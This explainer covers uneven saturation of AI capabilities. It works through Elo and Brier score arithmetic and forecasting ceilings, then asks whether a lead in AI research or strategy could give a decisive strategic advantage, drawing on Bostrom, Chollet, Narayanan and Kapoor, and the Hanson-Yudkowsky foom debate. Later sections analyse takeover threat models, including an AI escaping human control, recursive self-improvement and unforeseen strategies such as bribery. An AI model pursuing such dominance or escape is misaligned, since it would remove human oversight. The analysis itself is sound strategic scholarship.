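# Uneven saturation of AI capabilities and whether a lead in one open-ended domain could be decisive

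## What saturation, a lead and decisive advantage mean

The uneven saturation of AI capabilities is the idea that artificial intelligence (AI) systems will reach the limits of some activities long before they reach the limits of others. In some activities, a strong system soon comes close to the best possible performance, after which more intelligence or computing power changes little. Others, such as scientific research, engineering and strategy, may leave room to improve for much longer. Companies and states competing in AI would then draw level first in the activities with low limits, and the leader might stay ahead only in the rest. Writers on AI strategy disagree about how much this remaining lead would be worth, and some think it could let its holder dominate the world.

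### Ceiling, headroom and saturation

Tic-tac-toe, or noughts and crosses, is a simple example of an activity with a low limit. Players take turns marking squares on a three-by-three grid, and the first to get three in a row wins. If both play correctly, the game ends in a draw, and correct play is easy to learn. The second player has to answer a centre opening in a corner and a corner opening in the centre, and after that needs only to block lines and know one or two traps. No person or machine can beat someone who has learned this much.

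The *ceiling* of a domain (any activity that people or machines can do better or worse) is the best performance possible in it with any amount of intelligence or computing power. *Headroom* is the distance between present performance and the ceiling. *Saturation* is when performance is so near the ceiling that further improvement hardly changes results. Headroom can depend on the opponent. Against a small child who blunders, a tic-tac-toe player who sets traps will win more games than one who only blocks, so a little headroom remains, but there is none between two competent adults.

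Tic-tac-toe is a *closed game*, meaning it has fixed rules, a fixed set of moves and a defined end. Its ceiling on performance holds only while the players follow the rules. In *Logical game*, Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes chess as a set of rules from chess in the real world, where a player could bribe, drug or shoot the opponent, or rearrange the pieces while the opponent looks away. On his account, a definite example of a narrow domain has to be imaginary, such as a game of tic-tac-toe in a universe that contains only the board and the players and whose laws of physics are the rules of the game.

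An *open-ended domain* has no fixed list of moves or problems. Scientific research is the standard example, since part of the work is to find the problems. The Alignment Forum's *Rich domain* describes a related property: a domain is rich, relative to our intelligence, when it is too large and irregular for us to search out all the best strategies and we cannot easily prove that a given outcome is out of reach. The page orders some examples from least to most rich, starting with tic-tac-toe, chess and go as pure rules, then tic-tac-toe in the real world, the human brain, the Internet and the real world as a whole. This order is a judgement rather than a measurement. Chess is closed and so must have a ceiling, but it is so large that nobody has worked out perfect play.

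Open-ended domains may have ceilings too. For example, the temperatures between which a heat engine runs limit its efficiency, however clever its designer. For research or strategy as a whole, nobody knows where the ceiling is, or how much of the remaining room for improvement would matter in practice.

### Why the Elo scale has no top although chess does

Chess players measure strength with the Elo rating, a system that Arpad Elo devised and that the World Chess Federation adopted in 1970. Its core is a formula for the score that a player should expect against a given opponent, which Glickman and Doan (2025), in *The US Chess Rating system*, state for the American federation. With d for the player's rating minus the opponent's, the expected score E is

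E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0, so E is the average number of points per game. Equal players have d = 0 and expect 0.5. At a gap of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 gives 0.64. At 400 points, 10^(−1) is 0.1, and 1/1.1 gives 0.91. Berg, in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, expresses this relation as odds, which are ten to one for a 400-point advantage. The world federation, FIDE (2023), uses a table based on a slightly different curve, which gives 0.92 at 400 points.

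An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it can differ from the probability of winning. A score of 0.64 could come from 64 wins and 36 losses in a hundred games, or from 28 wins and 72 draws. Berg found that draws between equally rated chess programs become more common as their ratings rise, so the difference matters near the ceiling.

To see why the formula sets no maximum, solve it for the gap:

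d = 400 × log₁₀(E / (1 − E))

As E approaches 1, the right-hand side grows without limit. A player who scores 10 points out of 11 against the world champion should be rated 400 points above the champion, and a newcomer who does the same against that player should be rated another 400 points higher. The formula sets no maximum. A perfect score gives no finite gap, which FIDE calls "necessarily indeterminate" and records as a notional 800 points. The zero point is arbitrary, since adding 1,000 to every rating would leave every prediction unchanged.

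The game itself ends the series. After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is the actual score, E is the expected score and K is a constant, which FIDE sets at 20 for established players rated below 2400. A player therefore gains rating points only by scoring more than expected. Suppose a superhuman AI joins a club of competent tic-tac-toe players with a starting rating 400 points above everyone else's. Its expected score is 0.91 points a game. It draws its first game, scores 0.5 and loses about eight rating points. It keeps drawing, and loses slightly fewer points each time, until its rating meets those of the other members. The AI is as intelligent as before, but it cannot win because competent players can always force a draw.

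*Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (Friedel, 2026) makes the same argument about chess. Friedel, who co-founded the chess company ChessBase, holds that chess is in essence a draw and that a player who calculates deeply enough can always force one. He estimates that such players can no longer beat one another at a rating of around 4000. Nobody has proved that chess is a draw. The weaker claim, that perfect play exists and cannot be improved on, holds for chess as for any closed game.

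### Saturated tests, saturated domains and level rivals

Reports that AI systems have "converged" or that a task is "solved" often run together three conditions that can occur separately.

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks that developers use to compare their systems. It is *saturated* when the best systems get nearly every answer right, so their scores no longer separate them. A bright twelve-year-old and a professor of mathematics will both get full marks on a school arithmetic test, but the professor is still far ahead in mathematics, as a harder test would show.

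A *saturated domain* is an activity in which a better performer would get no better results. In tic-tac-toe, for example, no harder test would separate two competent players, because the game leaves no room for better play. Showing that a domain is saturated requires either a reason to think that better results are impossible or a measure that could have registered an improvement but did not. Scores near 100% are not enough, because percentages stop at 100 even if performance can still improve, whereas Elo ratings have no upper limit.

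*Level rivals* are competitors of whom none is ahead, however much room they have to improve. Two chess beginners may have identical ratings and score 0.5 against each other with almost all of chess left to learn, and either could pull ahead after a month of study. Rivals who are level at the ceiling will stay level because neither can improve. A domain can also saturate for the leader alone, who then cannot improve further or stop the others from catching up.

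### A lead in level and a lead in time

A *lead in level* is the difference between two competitors' performance at a given moment. A *lead in time* is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current performance. If both improve along the same path at a steady speed, the lead in level equals that speed multiplied by the lead in time, so either can be calculated from the other. If the speed changes, one lead can grow while the other shrinks.

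Suppose a domain has a ceiling of 100. The leader is at 90 and the follower is at 80. After six months, the follower reaches 90. Some years later, the leader is at 99 and the follower is at 98, but the next point is so hard to gain that the follower needs two years to reach 99. The lead has shrunk from ten points to one, but the follower's delay has grown from six months to two years. If one point hardly changes results, the longer delay does the follower little harm.

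Suppose a measure has no ceiling and the leader's score on it doubles every year. The leader scores 100 and the follower, a year behind, scores 50. Three years later the leader scores 800, and the follower, now only eight months behind, scores about 504. The lead in time has shrunk by a third, but the gap in scores has grown from 50 to almost 300. The ratio of the scores, meanwhile, has fallen from 2 to about 1.6. Which of these comparisons matters depends on what the score represents.

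The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, compares accelerating progress to two cyclists on a steep hill, where the gap widens when the leader reaches the top and speeds down the other side. He also gives an example in which a project needs a year to take its AI from human level to strong superintelligence, an intelligence far beyond any human's. The first nine months bring it to a "crossover", after which the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone working on it from outside, and the last three months bring it the rest of the way. A rival that starts six months later is three months short of the crossover when the leader finishes. The delay is still six months, but the difference in capability has become enormous. Bostrom chose these durations for illustration, and the result depends on the sudden acceleration after the crossover, since at a steady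 pace the rival would be halfway there.

Bostrom lists six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both pursued in the twentieth century. The second power followed the first after one month in human spaceflight, 49 months with the fission bomb, and about 60 months with missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads. Followers gained from espionage, published work and knowing that the technology was possible. Bostrom adds that a follower who falls too far behind may be unable to use the leader's advances.

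A *residual lead* is the advantage that a leader keeps in some domains after rivals have caught up in the saturated ones. It can be a lead in level, in time or both.

### Decisive strategic advantage

In the same book, Bostrom asks whether one AI project could get far enough ahead to have "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", which he calls a *decisive strategic advantage*. A project could have this advantage without using it to dominate the world. Bostrom uses a separate term, *singleton*, for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the global level. His example is the United States, which was the only nuclear power for some years after 1945. It may have had, or been able to get, a decisive military advantage, but it did not use it to create a singleton.

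That example is uncertain even in hindsight. In the online discussion of Bostrom's chapter that Katja Grace opened with *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one commenter doubted that a few atomic bombs would have beaten the Soviet Union, given that it had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not do so today.

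Decisive advantage is a high bar. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, distinguishes it from being "merely much more powerful", and recalls that the United States failed to impose its preferred governments in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq although it was stronger than each opponent by every measure. A state could also gain a better bargaining position, or the ability to win a major war with heavy losses, without gaining a decisive advantage. In the discussion that Grace opened, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a small project with a budget of a billion dollars would still be smaller than the world's militaries if it became a thousand times more productive. Another participant thought this was the wrong comparison, because a project that chose its targets well would not need to control most of the world's output.

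Christiano did see one way a narrow lead might be enough. If AI research capacity went quickly from a small part of the world's resources to most of them, a company could go from holding 0.01% of those resources to holding 90%. He thought such an abrupt change was not too likely and that a slow one would not matter much.

### Two questions and three views

The first question is in which domains a leading developer or state would keep a lead after its rivals have caught up in the saturated ones. The second is whether such a lead in a single open-ended domain would be enough to give it a decisive strategic advantage.

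The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* argues that most real problems have no vastly better solution left for a greater intelligence to find. On this view, leads fade in almost every domain. A second view starts from the claim in Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* and holds that a lead in one open-ended domain, such as AI research or strategy, could keep growing until it decided the outcome in every other domain. On a third view, such a lead may last but is not enough for domination, which also takes factories, armies, time and other people's compliance, and the scarcest of these limits what the leader can do.

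## The view that leads fade in almost every domain

The view that leads fade depends on the claim that most real activities have low ceilings. If so, a lead could last only in the few activities where better thinking keeps improving results, so the view's proponents have tried to show how rare these are.

### Why chess may be the exception

Chess is the usual example of a task in which machines have left people far behind. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that few real tasks resemble it. In a talk on the essay, Narayanan sorted the limits on human ability into three kinds. Chess players face a computational limit, since a person can examine far fewer lines of play than a machine can. Writing has an intrinsic limit, which presumably means that making a clear page clearer helps readers much less than making a muddled page clear. Medical researchers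 face a limit of knowledge, because nobody can work out by reasoning alone how a new drug will affect patients. Computing power by itself lifts only the computational limit.

The essay's main example is political forecasting. In a passage that the economist Noah Smith quotes in his newsletter Noahpinion, Narayanan and Kapoor say that such tasks have a high *irreducible error*, the error that remains however good the predictor is, given the information available. They think trained people are already close to that limit, so they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and use simple automated tools.

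They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. One reader of AI Snake Oil, the newsletter in which the pair presented the essay, suggested that people who notice someone working against their goals study what is happening and change their behaviour, so the persuader has to keep adapting. The pair's later newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, adds that the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections has not materialised. That is weak evidence of a ceiling, because it could also mean that few people tried or that they tried badly.

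The critical essay *ai is not normal technology* says both predictions, on forecasting and on persuasion, are already false or soon will be, and uses the history of chess to suggest how Narayanan and Kapoor's argument may age.

### The least error a forecaster can make

Irreducible error has an exact meaning in forecasting. The *Brier score* of a forecast is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Averaged over many questions, this is the mean squared error, so lower is better. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

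Suppose that an event has a true probability p, given the information available, and that a forecaster gives it the probability q. The event happens with probability p, and the score is then (1 − q)². Otherwise the score is q². The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The last term, (q − p)², comes from the forecaster's mistake and is zero when q equals p. The term p(1 − p) does not contain q, so no forecaster can reduce it. For an event with a true probability of 0.7, it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which is the lowest possible expected score.

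If the true probability of an event is 0.7, a forecaster who says 0.8 expects a Brier score of 0.22, and one who says 0.75 expects 0.2125. Halving the error improves the score by 0.0075, or about 3%, and halving it again would improve it by less than 0.002. Because the score depends on the square of the error, each further improvement in accuracy helps less than the one before.

Two forecasters this close to the floor would also be hard to tell apart. Suppose both answer independent questions of this kind, one giving probabilities that are always 0.05 too high and the other 0.1 too high. It would take about 150 questions, or 600 years of American presidential elections, for the better one's expected advantage to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck.

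### Why chaos limits prediction without any chance

A process can be unpredictable even if nothing in it is random. For example, one rule multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by ten and drops the digit before the decimal point. From 0.472915 it produces 0.72915, then 0.2915, and so on. Anyone who knew the starting number exactly could predict every later one. Someone who has measured only six decimal places loses one at each step and, after six steps, knows nothing about the current value, because it depends entirely on unmeasured digits. Measuring the starting number ten times more precisely extends the prediction by one step.

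Systems in which small errors grow in this way are called chaotic, and the weather is the standard example. In Noahpinion, Smith uses chaos to explain why even endless data might not help, since the effort needed to extract more information from it can grow without limit. Intelligence can help find the rule and choose what to measure, but it cannot supply the missing digits. Some features of chaotic systems are still predictable, though. Anyone can forecast that July will be warmer than January in London, even though nobody can forecast the weather on a given day next year.

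A reader of Noahpinion described a similar limit in planning. Many scheduling and search problems belong to a class called NP-hard, for which nobody knows a method that always finds the perfect answer and stays fast as the problem grows. If each extra delivery on a route doubled the work of finding the best route, a thousand times the computing power would allow only about ten more deliveries. Other readers replied that computers routinely solve very large problems of this kind, and that some of these problems can be approximated as closely as anyone wants. One is the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable load under a weight limit. Computers are therefore useful for such problems, but a leader gains little, because two rivals who are both within 1% of the best possible load have almost nothing left to compete over.

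### Intelligence as a conversion ratio

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, extends the argument from particular tasks to intelligence itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) responded to his 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", with *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). In March 2026 he posted a shorter argument on social media. He wrote that intelligence is a conversion ratio with an optimal bound, and that people wrongly think of it as a quantity without a limit, like height. Improving it is like "making the ball rounder". After a certain point the ball is almost a perfect sphere, and further work changes little.

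Alex Towell explains in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* that Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience into models that work in new situations. A system that needs ten examples to learn what another learns from a thousand is more intelligent by this measure. This efficiency must have a maximum, because no system can get more out of its experience than the experience contains. Chollet accepts that clever people are not quite at the maximum, and that machines will be faster and have better memories. But he thinks people can get most of those advantages too by using external tools.

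The argument for a bound is much stronger than the claim that people are close to it. As evidence for that claim, Towell cites the fact that people score about 85% on ARC, Chollet's test of reasoning from a few examples, while AI systems scored significantly lower. But OpenAI's o3 had already reached 87.5% on the original version of the test in December 2024, using a very large amount of computing. ARC scores measure correct answers and not the experience needed to reach them, so o3's result does not refute Chollet, but the scores no longer support him either.

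Smith had raised a similar possibility a year before Chollet's posts. He observed that the mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman at mathematics but sounds like a fairly smart ordinary person when he talks about films or where to have lunch. Smith suggested that it might not be possible to be much better than a thoughtful person at recommending lunch.

Towell objects that people are near the best possible only on problems that evolution prepared them for. A person can hold about seven items in mind at once. Someone who writes 500 variables in a notebook can still relate only a few at a time, and will miss any pattern that appears only when all 500 are considered together. Towell's example is AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, a task people had failed at for decades even with supercomputers.

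The example shows that unaided people were far from the ceiling in at least one important task. It is weaker evidence against Chollet's view than Towell thinks, because AlphaFold is a tool that people built and now use. For a contest between AI developers, how much room for improvement the task had before AI arrived matters far more than whether AlphaFold's results count as human or machine performance.

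### Reasoning between known facts

The investor Clifford Sosin offers another explanation for why some tasks would have much more headroom than others. He pictures knowledge as sparse facts, with reasoning filling the space between them. AI improves quickly at coding, mathematics and most administrative work because the spaces between the facts are smooth and answers are easy to check. As Sébastien summarises the rest of Sosin's argument in *The limit of intelligence is contact with reality*, biology, materials, economies and ecosystems are complex systems in which somebody has to run the experiment, build the prototype or wait for the clinical trial. Progress there is only as fast as the tests, however clever the person who designs them. Sosin still expects AI to change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, though not overnight.

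AlphaFold fits this picture better than it first appears to, because it learned from protein structures already determined by experiment and filled in the gaps between them. Filling gaps can therefore be very valuable when the known facts are dense enough.

Smith thinks the world's slow response to AI has made such arguments more attractive. AI systems have solved open problems in mathematics, yet employment and daily life have changed little and productivity growth is unremarkable. Either low ceilings or delay would explain this, so the slow response doesn't show whether ceilings are low. One of Smith's readers attributes it to the time it takes to build physical things, and the writer Ruxandra Teslo, whom Smith quotes, blames governance and other frictions.

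Sosin's argument also supports the opposite view. If facts are scarce and good reasoning is easy to get, the rival with the best laboratories or the most private data can stay ahead even after everyone's reasoning is equally good. Its lead would then come from its sources of facts rather than from its AI system.

### How much room forecasters have left

Assessing Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about forecasting requires an estimate of how far the best people are from the lowest possible error. The blogger Scott Alexander tries to provide one in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* on Astral Codex Ten, where he also notes that AI forecasters have come close to the accuracy of top people. He starts with a 2010 study that Daniel Reeves co-wrote, which compared prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes, with simple statistical models. The markets' typical error was only 3% smaller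 than the models' for sports and 6% smaller for films' box-office takings. Reeves concludes that the simple models may already be close to the best anyone could do.

Alexander replies that sport is a poor guide because leagues use salary caps and draft systems to make teams equal and keep results uncertain. Reeves and his co-authors had expected this objection and repeated their calculation for the 37% of games in which a team with a winning record played one with a losing record. The crudest model, which used only home advantage, did worse on these games. But the best market's error was 13.0 points, against 13.5 for a model that also used the teams' win-loss records, so the market's advantage stayed small.

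Politics and war seem easier to predict than sport. In the sports data, good forecasters beat a constant answer of 50% by 0.04 Brier points. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, where most questions are about geopolitics, professional forecasters beat it by 0.13. A constant 50% scores 0.25, so the professionals score about 0.12, and the floor for such questions is at or below that on average. The result doesn't show how far below, and the professionals' gain could be three times as large because they are closer to the floor than the sports forecasters are to theirs.

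Alexander estimates the remaining distance from the size of earlier advances. He uses a scale on which professional forecasters score about 35, the world's best forecasting team, Samotsvety, scores 40 to 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. He then asks what probability the best possible AI would assign, on average, to an event that will happen but that the prediction market currently puts at 50%.

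| Assumed gain over the best people | Ceiling on the scale | AI's average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| As large as the markets' gain over simple models | 56 | 54% |
| As large as Samotsvety's gain over earlier experts | 65 | 56% |
| As large as the best possible chess play's gain over top players | 85 | 62% |

None of these calculations measures the floor. Alexander calls parts of them napkin mathematics, and he gives AI about a 70% chance of going far beyond the best human forecasters. The chess estimate is the least convincing because chess has no chance or hidden information. Its irreducible error is therefore zero, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on the irreducible error in politics being large. The table is still useful as a rough guide to scale, since even in its most generous row the forecaster gives only a 62% probability to an event that will happen.

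### How new information lowers the floor

The probability of 0.7 in the Brier example was the best estimate from a given body of information, and the floor changes for a forecaster who learns more. Suppose a forecaster could find out something, such as the result of an unpublished poll, that splits events of this kind into two equal groups, one with a 95% chance and the other with a 45% chance, which still average 70%. The floor is 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475, for the first group and 0.45 × 0.55, or 0.2475, for the second. The average floor falls from 0.21 to 0.1475.

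That is a gain of 0.0625. The forecaster who was off by 0.1 would have gained only 0.01 from perfect reasoning on the old information. So when forecasters are already good, finding the right fact can be worth several times as much as getting better at interpreting the facts they have.

A better reasoner may also be better at finding such facts, by knowing which poll to commission or which public records to combine. Alexander adds that good forecasters can notice questions that nobody has asked, such as whether a new pandemic is a danger. The Brier score doesn't measure this, because it covers only the questions on the list. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is therefore strongest for a fixed question with public information, such as who will win next month's election, and weaker for a government's intelligence service, which chooses its own questions and can pay for private information.

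### What a small edge is worth

Small differences in accuracy can be worth a lot in competition. Suppose a prediction market prices an event at 75% and one trader knows the true probability is 70%. The market's expected Brier score is only 0.0025 above the lowest possible. A contract that pays one dollar if the event does not happen costs 25 cents and is worth 30 cents on average, so the trader expects a return of 20%. A trader who could make many independent bets like this, staking a fifteenth of the available money each time, would typically double the money in about 110 bets.

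The profit depends on other traders not knowing the same thing. Once the trader bets large sums, the price moves towards 70% and the opportunity closes. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten argued that if everyone in a market uses similar superhuman forecasters, any such opportunity will vanish at once. So a small edge pays well only while one side alone has it. This fits the view that leads fade, but the leader can profit before rivals catch up and keeps the money afterwards.

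### Level with people and level with each other

The view claims both that people perform near the best possible level and that rival AI systems will perform about equally well, and these claims need separate evidence. If people are near the best possible level on a task, all AI systems that match them will perform about equally well, because none can improve much further. But rival systems can also perform about equally well on tasks where people are far from that level.

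Chess shows how leads fade. When a computer first beat the world champion in 1997, people could still win if the computer gave up a pawn. According to Astral Codex Ten, machines can now give up the equivalent of 2.4 pawns and still hold their own, so top human players were far from perfect play. But Berg's work on ratings showed that the strongest programs draw more and more of their games against one another as they improve, so they are becoming evenly matched at a level far above any person.

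The distinction affects which countries are safe. If people are near the ceiling in strategy or persuasion, even a country with no AI has little to fear from a rival's AI in those tasks. If only the AI systems are level with each other, a country with a strong system can compete, but a country without one is as badly off as a grandmaster playing a chess program.

Past human achievement is a poor guide to where the ceiling is. A commenter on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, paraphrased the group as arguing that every field has geniuses whom people take for the limit of human potential until a greater one surpasses them. This argument has less force in election forecasting, where even a greater genius could not score below p(1 − p) without new information.

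### Copying, tacit knowledge and regularities too diffuse for people

Smith argues in Noahpinion that Chollet could be right about intelligence and still wrong about how much AI will change. He gives three reasons, each with different consequences for a lead.

AI systems can be copied, so anyone with money can build more data centres and run more of them at once, while the number of human minds depends on births. Chollet's ratio limits what a system learns from each piece of experience, but not the number of systems or the amount of experience. Similarly, a solar panel can convert only part of the sunlight that falls on it, but its owner can buy more panels. Rivals with equally good AI could therefore differ greatly in how much work their AI does. A reader of Noahpinion objected that capital has diminishing returns and wears out, so owners eventually stop adding to it. Smith agreed, and said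 he expects more machines behind each worker, not endless growth.

Smith also points to AI's handling of data. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that, if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre high. He says nobody can steal the method because it consists of countless small tricks spread among many employees, who do not always know they use them. AI that watched every worker and sensor in a plant could work out such tricks and test improvements quickly. If this succeeds, Smith notes, it will help lagging firms catch up, and some of today's most durable industrial leads could shrink. He expects it to speed up the leading firms as well, so the size of the gap would depend on which effect was stronger. One reader doubted that recordings are enough, since they show what workers do but not why.

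His third reason bears on irreducible error. Researchers spent decades looking for simple laws behind human language and made little progress. Language models now produce fluent text, although nobody can state the rules they follow. Smith uses the term "cloud laws" for patterns like these, which are real and useful but too diffuse for a person to grasp or explain. He suggests that economics, politics or turbulent air may contain more of them. If so, some of the error that looks irreducible in these fields is only error that people cannot reduce, and the best human forecasters are further from the floor than their results suggest.

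Smith admits that the idea is speculative. One reader objected that engineers already control many systems without understanding them, using simple devices that measure a deviation and correct it, and that AI has so far added little. Smith replied by asking why such devices had never produced language. The example of language shows that at least one domain has patterns that people could not write down as rules. Whether politics has them too is an empirical question, which could be settled by testing whether AI forecasters with the same information as the best human forecasters keep improving after surpassing them.

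## The view that a lead in one open-ended domain could be decisive

Chess programs far surpass every human player, but their skill brings no power over people. Anyone who thinks that a lead in one domain could let its holder dominate the world therefore has to show that the domain leaves much room for improvement and that ability in it brings power outside it. Most of the arguments come from Yudkowsky, Bostrom and a few others who had in mind a single AI system that escapes human control. The arguments can apply to a company or state with better AI than its rivals, although it would also have to keep that AI obedient.

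### Why real activities may leave so much room

Yudkowsky's argument for headroom builds on his contrast between chess as pure rules and chess in the real world. Real-world chess is a rich domain because nobody can list everything a player might try. A tournament player can choose a weaker move likely to confuse this opponent, annoy him until he miscalculates, bribe the referee, or tamper with the cameras to make the opponent appear to have cheated. Yudkowsky traces this openness to physics, in which everything affects everything else, so that even a pebble thrown on Earth pulls very slightly on the Moon.

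One experiment with electronic circuits produced an unforeseen option of this kind. An evolutionary search program, which tries many random variations of a design and keeps the best, had to find a circuit that would keep time. It found one whose transistors worked as a radio and picked up a regular signal from outside. A person listing the ways to build a clock from those parts would probably not have included radio.

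Yudkowsky thinks almost all real problems are like this. In the working version of his claim, which is more cautious, he asks us to allow at least a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence with almost any freedom of action could find strategies we cannot anticipate. He wrote it for people who design safety precautions, for whom underestimating a machine is much worse than overestimating it. It is a good reason for caution but weak evidence of headroom, because a strategy that nobody foresaw may still be worth little. If two chess players both know about bribes, but the referee is honest and the hall has good cameras, they will mostly have to win by playing chess.

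There are more specific reasons to expect headroom in research, engineering and strategy. In research and engineering, solved problems raise new ones. Once biologists could work out a protein's structure, they could ask how to design proteins that do not exist in nature, and each lighter battery lets engineers reconsider vehicles once ruled out. In strategy, opponents adapt, so the best strategy keeps changing and the search for it never ends. A tank tactic that wins one war may fail in the next because the other side has bought anti-tank missiles. But adaptation also helps followers, who can prepare against the leader's known methods.

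Strategy also depends on prediction, which chaos and missing information limit. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala accepts these limits but argues that people may be far from reaching them. His main evidence is the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting contest that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped to run. Its best participants, the "superforecasters", beat professional intelligence analysts who could read classified material. On the Brier scale, where lower scores are better and always answering 50% scores 0.25, superforecasters scored 0.125 at the end of the first year and the other participants 0.185. Superforecasters were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead.

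These results show that ordinary forecasters had a lot to gain from better methods. They are weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about trained people, because superforecasters may already be close to the limit.

Skill also helps when outcomes are uncertain. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, whom Sotala cites, describe poker and warfare as domains in which no move guarantees success but the best moves reliably improve the chances. Small advantages add up. If one side has a 55% chance of winning each engagement, and the engagements are independent, it will win most of 101 engagements about 84% of the time, and most of 1,001 more than 99.9% of the time. Real wars favour the better side less than this calculation suggests, since one early defeat can decide many later battles.

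Strategists may have trouble improving, however, even if there is much room to do so. Sotala cites a comparison of professions by James Shanteau, who found that weather forecasters, test pilots and chess masters become experts, while intelligence analysts and court judges often do not. Weather forecasters do the same task every day and soon learn whether they were right, whereas intelligence analysts face a different question each time and may never find out. An AI learning grand strategy from experience would have the analysts' problem, unless it could learn from sufficiently realistic simulations.

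### A firm whose tools improve its tools

In late 2008, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how headroom might turn into power, and in particular whether one AI project could pull away from the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts. "Foom" is their word for a very fast rise in an AI's abilities. Hanson opened with a thought experiment about a firm that need not have any AI.

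Tools often help to improve other tools. If tools of type A help to improve type B, B helps to improve C, and C helps to improve A, the whole set can get better quickly for a while. Hanson thinks such episodes usually run out, and that no more than three in human history have had a large and lasting effect on world economic growth. He imagines a firm, UberTool, that has found a promising set of this kind. It sells a few minor patents but keeps its main improvements to itself and uses them to make its own toolmakers more productive. It plans to continue in private until its costs are so low that it can enter most industries and dominate them. Hanson asks what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

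His own doubt comes from the career of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart described how computers could help people think and build better computer tools. He led a skilled team that built such tools, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. Few people have been so far ahead in such a general technology. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, his team dispersed, and its tools do not seem to have made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubts that it would have changed much if Engelbart had travelled to the future and seen modern software. Good tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of makers and users. Hanson asked why, if UberTool is implausible, a small team of self-improving AIs should be any more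 plausible.

### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky replies that Engelbart's tools improved the wrong part of the work. Most of the labour of writing a paper or inventing a device happens unseen in the brain, and a better way to cut and paste text doesn't help with that. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of a writer's effort went into struggling with the typewriter, an improvement he expected to be 20% would be 2%.

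To say when improvements keep going, Yudkowsky borrows a quantity from nuclear physics, where k is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. Here k is the size of the further gain that each gain makes possible, as a multiple of the original one. If the first gain is g, the total is

g + kg + k²g + … = g / (1 − k), when k is less than 1

If k is 0.2, a first gain of 50% grows to 62.5% and stops. If k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. Yudkowsky compares ordinary tools to a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the computer can run. Using the compiler on itself may make it 50% faster, but only once, because a faster compiler is no better at finding the next improvement.

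A firm also gets most of its progress from other people. Yudkowsky gives the example of a firm that produces 1% of the advances it uses, so a 50% improvement in its own methods raises its overall progress by only 0.5%. In the formula, a firm that does a share s of the relevant work has a multiplier of s × k. If k were 1.5 for a firm that did everything itself, a real firm would need to do two-thirds of the work to keep the multiplier at 1, and Engelbart's team did far less than that. Yudkowsky concludes that a tool that is itself a mind would be different, since it could take over more and more of the thinking that outsiders now do.

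Hanson objected that many innovations change what people are able to improve, and asked why only changes to the mind should count as recursive. He thought an office worker with a modern computer must be far more than 10% more productive than one in 1950, even at making better computer tools. The disagreement was about the size of k for ordinary technology, which neither side measured.

Yudkowsky then used the computer industry to explain why leads have usually stayed small. Computers have helped to design better computers for decades, but no country used this to take over the world. Every improvement needed chip factories, electricity and the work of other laboratories, all of which were open to rivals. He thinks even a modern computer sent back to the Soviet Union in 1950 would not have let it take over the world. A machine that could build almost anything from atoms, including copies of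 itself, would be much more dangerous in the same hands, because its owner would no longer need suppliers. More generally, he argues that races become less stable as the leader does more of its own research and manufacturing.

One of Yudkowsky's examples is software copies of human researchers that run 10,000 times as fast as a brain. At that speed, a 50-minute lead gives the leader's researchers almost a year of extra working time, which they can use to make themselves faster still. Yudkowsky says he doesn't believe this will happen, and he describes ways the scenario would fail. If the first copies ran at a hundredth of human speed, they would give nobody an advantage. If countries developed self-copying factories gradually, with one country's machines making 90% of their own parts and another's 99%, no country would suddenly be the only one to have them, and all of them would still have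 their nuclear missiles.

Hanson answered with his 1999 essay against "dreams of autarky", the habit of imagining future groups as far more self-sufficient than real ones are. He noted that a self-sufficient colony would be easier to build in Antarctica than in space, yet hardly anyone wants to build one there. Isolated groups become more capable over time, but groups that trade improve too and stay far ahead. Yudkowsky replied that some work does move in-house. An ordinary computer, for example, does most of its hard calculations on its own chips, although it could cheaply send them to faster specialised machines elsewhere. Hanson thought this showed only what suits present conditions. The exchange left open which pattern AI research would follow. A laboratory's AI may do a growing share of the thinking, but its chips come from a supply chain that no laboratory owns.

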